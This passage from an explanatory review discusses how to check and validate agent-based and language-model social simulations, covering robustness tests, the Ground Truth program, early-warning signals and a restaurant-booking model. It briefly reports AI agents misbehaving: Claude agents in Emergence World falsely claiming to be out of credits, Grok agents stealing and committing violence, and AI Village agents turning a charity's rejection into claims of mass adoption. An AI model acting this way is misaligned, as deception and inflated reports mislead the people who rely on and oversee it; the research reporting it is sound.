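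A researcher therefore cannot assume that a group is about as sensitive to wording as a single agent. There is also no single format that is safe for all models. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, changing personas from bullet points to prose strongly affected how much GPT-5.2 agents with similar views clustered together, but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

### Do the agents carry out the rule?

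Hand-written agents follow the rule in their code, but language models may not follow the researcher's instructions, so the researcher has to check that they do. In the voting experiment, for example, the saboteurs drifted towards cooperation.

Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested this with a rule whose correct result is known. In the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion, an agent moves to the average opinion of its neighbours, ignoring any whose opinions are too far from its own. Suppose an agent at 0.2 ignores opinions more than 0.9 away. If its neighbours are at 0.4, 0.6 and −0.9, it ignores the last one and moves to 0.5.

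Ju and colleagues turned each number into a statement about free markets and planned economies, then had a language model read the neighbours' posts and update its view. They turned the answer back into a number so they could compare every step with the formula. With their best prompts and 20 fully connected agents, Llama 2 took the wrong side in 11.8% of updates. In the original prompt, they asked whether a post's position was 1 and told the model to choose −1 otherwise. The error rate rose to 44.0% when they asked whether the position was 1 or −1, and to 49.3% when they asked directly for a score from −5 to 5.

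Ju and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable for building theories. But those two changes affected only the prompt that turns text back into a number, so the agents may have updated their opinions just as well as before, while their opinions were recorded incorrectly. This would be equally damaging in a sweep, because the order parameter would be wrong and the map could show a split population where there was none.

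Some changes helped for no obvious reason. Removing line breaks and apostrophes from all the prompts cut Llama 3's average error from 2.1 to 1.2 on the scale from −5 to 5. The models in this study are old, and newer ones probably follow such a simple rule better. The method is still useful because researchers can test any new model on a rule whose results they can calculate before using it to simulate rules whose results they can't.

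### Checking a surprising phase

It makes sense to do the easiest checks first, starting with running the same setting again. If rule-following agents give a different result with the same seed, something in the program is not under the researcher's control. Language models may give different results even with the same seed. Pasichnyk's two runs at an upkeep of 2 had the same seed but different numbers of trades, attacks and survivors.

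Researchers can check whether a surprising result was a fluke by rerunning the simulation with new random seeds. Galán and colleagues warn that a result may occur only once in a thousand runs. A search of 30,000 runs will produce about thirty such flukes, and researchers will notice them because they look unusual. To estimate how common the result is, researchers should therefore count only the new runs, not the one they first noticed.

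The next check is to vary incidental choices such as the update order, the grid or network, the length of the run, the wording of the prompts and the language model. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) repeated runs in which all players updated at once, but with players updating at different times. Some numbers changed, but the same learning rules replaced the others.

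The restaurant model does less well on this check. With requests in random order, it produced the slightly surprising result that fewer people eat when half the 80 diners have assistants than when all of them do.

| Order of requests | Diners who eat if half have assistants | Diners who eat if all have assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54 | 61 |
| Assistants first | 39 | 61 |
| Ordinary diners first | 73 | 61 |

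The surprising result disappears if ordinary diners book first. It still has some value, because software usually books faster than people do, but the sweep should vary the booking order, and any report of the result should state the order used.

If the phase survives, someone who has not seen the code should rebuild the simulation from its written description. This can expose errors in the program and gaps in the description. Galán and colleagues note that papers usually describe a formal model, while the results come from a computer's approximation of it. If an AI system writes both versions, both may contain the same mistake. Researchers can make the comparison easier by publishing the results of individual runs. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) does this and includes a ledger listing the file and calculation behind every number in the article.

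Researchers should then remove the supposed cause and leave everything else alone. In the restaurant model, the supposed cause is that assistants cancel their spare tables too late for anyone else to use them. If the assistants released these tables immediately, all 80 diners would eat, as the explanation predicts. The test is much less informative if it also changes something else. Zhou and colleagues deleted a single instruction in the fake-news experiment, which makes that test easier to interpret than their redesign of the friendship experiment.

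The last step is to explain the mechanism well enough to predict something new. A phase that nobody can explain may still be real, but it is hard to predict where else it will appear. In Nowak and May's game, the score calculation gives such a prediction for players who update one at a time. A lone convert on a straight side turns back only if 4b is greater than 7, which means b is above 1.75. Below that value, the convert should stay, its neighbours should follow, and the block of defectors should shrink. This fits the later finding that cooperation survives one-at-a-time updating for some values of b. A few runs with b on either side of 1.75 would test the prediction directly.

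## How much does a simulated failure tell us about a real society?

Once researchers have ruled out faults in a simulation, they know that its rules produce the failure. They might then make any of four claims about what the failure means for a real society, and each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | In the restaurant model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is possible | Assistants that only try to help their users can leave people without dinner while tables stand empty | A run that passes the checks for faults, or a derivation |
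| The mechanism is plausible | Real assistants would over-book and cancel late | Observations of each step in real life |
| The boundary lies near a given value | Shortages begin once about 6% of diners have assistants | Measured values of every parameter behind the boundary, with margins of error |
| A real society will cross it | In some city, more than 6% of diners will have such assistants | A forecast of adoption, and of how people respond along the way |

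A sweep can establish only the first claim on its own. That claim is modest, but it can still overturn beliefs such as "nobody loses out as long as every assistant serves its user well."

The third claim is demanding because, even if the formula is correct, small measurement errors can move a boundary a long way. With 1.25 tables per diner and five bookings per assistant, the formula puts the boundary at 6.25%. If a survey measures tables per diner to within 5%, the boundary could be anywhere from 4.7% to 7.8%. If the average assistant might also book anywhere from three to seven tables, the range widens to between 3% and 16%.

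### Why might the failure not carry over?

Simple models leave out institutions that could cause or prevent a failure. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) give the example of Schelling's model, which makes segregation look like a natural result of people's preferences and ignores structural racism and redlining (the refusal of mortgages in certain neighbourhoods). A city council that relied on the model might conclude that there were no discriminatory practices to ban.

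People also adapt. Restaurants that lose money every evening could ask for a card number or refuse anyone who has cancelled twice. A published forecast might prompt them to do this, which would make the forecast wrong. But adaptation can also make things worse. Once tables are scarce, an assistant that tries to book ten does better than one that tries to book five, and at ten bookings each the boundary falls to 2.8%.

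AI models also change, and providers withdraw old versions, so a map stays useful for longer if its axes describe behaviour rather than model names. The boundary that De Marzo and colleagues found for groups of language models depends on conformity and bias. A developer could measure both in a new model by questioning single agents, then use the old map to predict whether groups of them can get stuck. This works as long as the new model's choices follow the same S-shaped curve.

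Even a close match with real data leaves the cause uncertain. As Larooij and Törnberg point out, an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but several other mechanisms may produce the same one. A city could look segregated because its residents wanted a few similar neighbours or because its banks refused them loans. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a case where the two lead to different predictions. If banks are the cause, segregation should shrink after lending rules change, even if residents' preferences stay the same.

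Finally, some parameters have no real-world counterpart that anyone can measure. In the value lock-in model, the parameter α is the strength of an assistant's pull on its user. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as a proxy that combines how closely the assistant sticks to its picture of the user, how well its behaviour fits the user's values, and how compelling it is. A developer knows how fast an assistant updates its picture of the user, but to estimate α, the developer would have to give some users assistants with a deliberately wrong picture and see how far their values moved, which would be hard to justify. Using the model also requires specifying which values would best suit present conditions, and people disagree about that.

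### How do researchers check a simulation against reality?

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers validate simulations in which language models play people. Their database search in March 2025 returned 209 papers, and they added others from reference lists. They kept 35 in which several language-model agents interacted and the aim was to reproduce human social behaviour.

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 relied mainly on them. Typically, someone looks at the simulation and decides whether it seems believable. Some researchers asked a language model to make this judgement, which is circular. Roughly half the studies objectively compared the simulation with outside evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. Knowing that the agents write like people helps little if the simulation is meant to show how a social network's algorithm affects its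 users. Researchers would need to compare whom the agents follow and what they share.

Most of the studies also used a single run. One person classified all the papers. Practice may have improved since the search, but the title of a 2026 position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, suggests that the problem persists.

Much of this criticism is less serious when the real society consists of AI agents, because the simulation can use the same model and nobody has to show that the model behaves like a person. The simulated environment still has to match the real one. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) reports that collective outcomes often depend on who sees what, when agents act and which rules constrain them. An AI-embedded society also contains people, so the original criticism still applies to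 simulations of them.

### Could researchers recover the rules of a simulated society?

To argue that a mechanism is plausible, researchers have to infer the causes of a society's behaviour. In a real society, nobody can check that inference against the known causes. DARPA (2017), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Ground Truth that avoided this problem by giving social scientists simulated societies whose builders knew the rules.

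*The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes how four teams each built a world: a city with 10,000 inhabitants, a system of financial governance, a region hit by hurricanes, and a state in conflict. Two research teams, led by the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University, studied all four. They could request surveys, interviews and experiments, but they had no direct contact with the builders and sent their questions through a separate evaluation team.

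The programme had three rounds, each with three tests. The researchers first had to explain the world by listing its variables and drawing the causal links between them. They then had to predict events, such as how many people would catch a disease. Last, they had to prescribe actions to reach a goal, such as minimizing hurricane casualties.

*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for the two teams over the three rounds.

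| World | Variables found | Causal links found | Acceptable predictions | Acceptable prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 17–45% | 4–17% | 4–35% | 25–100% |
| Financial governance | 36–58% | 2–15% | 11–75% | 33–83% |
| Hurricanes | 30–62% | 6–24% | 13–44% | 40–87% |
| Conflict | 6–47% | 0–27% | no valid result | no valid result |

The teams never found more than 27% of the causal links, and most of the links they proposed were wrong. The best accuracy score was 43%.

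More data did not reliably help. A third team repeated the first round's explanation test, first with the data the other two had collected and then with everything the simulations had produced. In the hurricane world, it found 31% or 41% of the variables with the other teams' data, depending on whose it used, and 74% with the full data. In financial governance, the share fell from 33% or 42% to 30%. Across the programme, Naugle and colleagues found no significant correlation between the amount of data and any score, although they had too few results to detect a modest effect.

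In the second round, only 4% of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions about the city were acceptable, but all of its prescriptions were. This could mean that people can steer a society without understanding it well. The test for prescriptions may also have been easier. In slides on the programme, Naugle (2020) counts a prescription as successful if it moved the outcome in the desired direction, and a guess would often do that.

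The Chicago team explains some of the failures in *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022). It reports that variable names misled the analysts, who assumed that a familiar label meant a familiar process. They expected some features because they seemed fundamental to human behaviour, and overlooked others, such as hunger, because they seemed too basic to mention. Most methods failed when used alone. The team discovered more when separate groups tried competing approaches to the same world.

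These scores are a reason for caution when inferring a mechanism from real data, since real societies allow far fewer experiments. But they may understate what social scientists can do, because researchers already know a good deal about hunger in real people, while a variable called "hunger" in an invented world can follow any rule its builder likes. The builders did not try to reproduce real societies, so the percentages do not carry over to them directly.

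### Does a more realistic simulation help?

Emergence World is one of the most detailed simulations of an AI society. Akkil and colleagues gave each of five towns more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, New York's actual weather and access to live news. Agents had to obtain energy to survive, and could propose and vote on laws. The towns had the same rules, roles and starting resources.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Violence, theft and arson | Government |
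|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout | Regular votes with some dissent |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, with frequent disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Rose rapidly until everyone died | A few proposals |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 10 | Very little | No votes |

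The simulation's detail revealed lying that a simple model, in which agents could only steal or not steal, would have missed. The Claude town had no crime, but it had the most confirmed lying. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and asked for help when the town's ledger showed that it still had some.

The five towns establish the first of the four claims, that populations with the same rules and the same start can end very differently when they run on different models. The towns are much weaker evidence of how often each outcome occurs. Akkil and colleagues say that they ran every town several times and that the broad outcome was consistent, but they published only one run per town and didn't say how many they did. If a town ends the same way in three runs out of three, the true probability of that ending could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Ten out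 of ten would raise the lower limit to 74%.

One run is also weak evidence about why agents behaved differently in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the surrounding population restrained the Grok agents there, but the difference between towns may come from roles, chance encounters or early luck. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town broke the rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions, a thirteenfold difference between copies of one model in a single run.

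Akkil and colleagues also think early observations could predict a town's fate, because the towns had clearly diverged within a week. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two of the populations had already died out by then. A proper test would need many runs of one town, with a forecast recorded after the first day or two of each.

Some projects give up control altogether. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, where 27 agents with their own computers work together for eight hours a day, and compares it to a field site. In one project, the agents built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity Heifer International politely turned it down. The agents recorded the reply as evidence of interest. By the end of the project, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more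 than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Few modellers would have thought to include a parameter for how much more favourable a rejection sounds each time an agent summarises it. Now that the failure is known, someone could build a simple model of it and vary how often agents summarise and whether they keep the original reply.

Detail makes repeated runs expensive, however. Larooij and Törnberg worked out the cost of a fairly plain simulation with 100 agents, ten interactions per agent at each step, and 100 steps. That takes 100,000 model calls. At prices from June 2025 and with short messages, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1. A sweep of two parameters at ten values each, with ten runs per setting, would therefore cost $5,000 or $100,000. (Their paper gives the larger figure as half a million dollars, but this doesn't match its own price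 per run.)

$5,000 would pay for the whole sweep with the cheaper model or 50 runs with the better one. Fifty runs might cover ten settings with five seeds each, and five runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. More detailed simulations also require more choices that could affect the result. Ye and colleagues note that open-ended simulations add decisions about communication, memory and the platform's feedback. A careful researcher would want to vary all of these.

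### Mapping cheaply before testing in detail

As a compromise, Tomašev and colleagues favour mapping the settings with a simple model, then testing a few regions in detail. Suppose the simple model covers 10,000 settings and the budget allows 60 detailed runs. Twenty could test settings where the simple model predicts a failure. Another twenty could test settings on either side of the boundary, to see whether it moves in the detailed model. The last twenty should go to random settings where the simple model predicts no failure, because a mechanism missing from that model could cause one there. If none of those twenty runs fails, the failure rate in that region could still be as high as 14%. The second stage is therefore much better at confirming predicted failures than at ruling out others.

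The two stages can disagree, as they did in Huang and Xiao's car-rental study. Stopping after the rule-based version would have given roughly the right mechanism but the wrong numbers.

Researchers can also mix the two kinds of agent in one population. *SocioVerse2* simulates a social network in which language models play the core users and written rules control the ordinary ones. This allows a larger population for the same number of model calls, but only by assuming that the rules cover everything ordinary users do.

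*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using detailed simulations as a source of hypotheses and as a test before field experiments, but not as a replacement for them. For AI societies, the next stage after simulation could be a small deployment that its operator can easily stop.

### When do the details not matter?

Defenders of simple models reply that many details don't affect collective behaviour. Physicists have good evidence for this in some systems. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom has four neighbours on a square grid and six on a triangular one. As the grid gets wider, the peak in fluctuations grows as the width to the power 1.75 in both cases, so a researcher could use either grid to find that exponent.

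But the temperature at which the magnet changes phase is about 60% higher on the triangular grid. So insensitivity to detail can support a claim about what kind of change will happen without supporting one about where the boundary lies.

The result is also limited to gradual transitions in very large systems where influence is short-range. The altered detail must not change the number of dimensions or the symmetry between the possible states. Language models often break that symmetry by preferring one answer, as De Nobili's agents did when they chose between yes and no.

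Details can also cancel out simply because the boundary depends on a total. In the restaurant model, that total is the number of requests, so only the average number of bookings each assistant attempts affects the boundary. The boundary stays at 6.25% whether every assistant tries to book five tables or half try for nine and half for one. But the way bookings are divided among assistants does affect the harm. When a quarter of the 80 diners have assistants, about 57 people eat if every assistant tries for five tables and about 54 if half try for nine and half for one, because the ninth booking adds very little to a diner's chance of getting a table.

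Individual quirks can average out, as in Itkin's simulated economy, but this is less likely in AI societies than in human ones because copies of one model may share the same quirk.

The evidence from social simulations is mixed. Boke and colleagues got only a few kinds of map from many versions of Schelling's model, which supports the defenders, but the sensitivity of GPT-5.2 agents to the format of a persona does not. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which compared the language model Llama 4 with people in cooperation games on networks, is somewhere in between. Overall cooperation among the agents changed over time much as it did among people, but individual agents varied less and responded to others differently. Such a simulation might be adequate for predicting total cooperation under the tested conditions. It would be risky to use it to predict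 what happens when a group of defectors joins, since that depends on how individuals respond to defectors.

### What measurements could test a predicted boundary?

An operator who controls a parameter can test a boundary directly. A booking company could allow assistants for 2%, 5%, 8% and 11% of diners in four similar towns. Before starting, it would record its prediction that only the last two towns will have shortages. It could then repeat the test in towns with 1.5 tables per diner, where the formula gives a boundary of 12.5%. If the boundary moved as predicted, that would be evidence for the mechanism as well as the number. The company should also decide in advance when to stop the test, because some people will go without dinner if the prediction is correct.

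Nobody should cross the boundary into a more serious failure on purpose, but researchers can look for signs that it is getting closer. The best-known sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes increasingly long to recover from small shocks. A small disturbance in a stable system typically shrinks as e^(−rt), where t is time and r is the rate of recovery. At many tipping points, r falls to zero.

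The model of conformity by De Marzo and colleagues makes this concrete. If time is counted in updates per agent, the recovery rate is

r = 1 − β(1 − m²),

where β is conformity and m is the balance of opinion. Suppose a group with β = 2 has settled on one opinion, and repeated changes to the agents' prompt bias them more and more towards the other. The group tips when this bias reaches 0.266.

| Bias towards the other opinion | Updates per agent to undo half of a small disturbance | Correlation between measurements one update apart |
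|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.265 | 7.8 | 0.92 |

The last column is useful because researchers can calculate it without causing a shock. If a system recovers slowly, each measurement resembles the one before. Fluctuations also grow, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. *Human Values Matter* (2026) used the correlation between successive measurements to judge whether changing the values of language-model agents moved their community closer to a tipping point.

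The table also shows that the warning can come late. At a bias of 0.25, the group is 94% of the way to the boundary but still recovers within a few updates. A small group could tip by chance before the slowing became noticeable. A sudden shock can also push a system across the boundary without warning. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found signs of slowing in 88.2% of students before they dropped out, but notes that an abrupt event, such as moving to another town, may leave no time for those signs to appear.

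False alarms are the opposite problem. Fluctuations grow if the outside shocks get bigger, even when the system recovers as quickly as ever. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an AI-assisted project that built a subtler case. Its systems had ten interacting parts. The basic recovery rates stayed the same, but the way the parts affected one another changed, so that a disturbance could grow for a while before it died away. The standard test, which looks for rising fluctuations and correlations, raised false alarms about these systems and did worse with more data.

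A sign that usually precedes a failure may still be of little use if it is also common at other times. Suppose 10% of students drop out, and signs of slowing appear in 88% of those who drop out and a third of those who stay. All of these rates except the 88% are invented. Only about 23% of the alarms would then be correct. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that, in data from real beehives, slowing did not give useful early warning of colony collapse.

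If researchers know the mechanism, they can often measure something more specific. In the restaurant model, a fall in the number of unbooked tables warns of a shortage before anyone is turned away, because everyone who wants a table gets one until the boundary. With 80 diners and five bookings per assistant, each additional percentage point of diners with assistants takes up 3.2 of the 20 spare tables. A restaurant owner who saw the number of unbooked tables fall from 20 to 10 would know that the town was halfway to a shortage.
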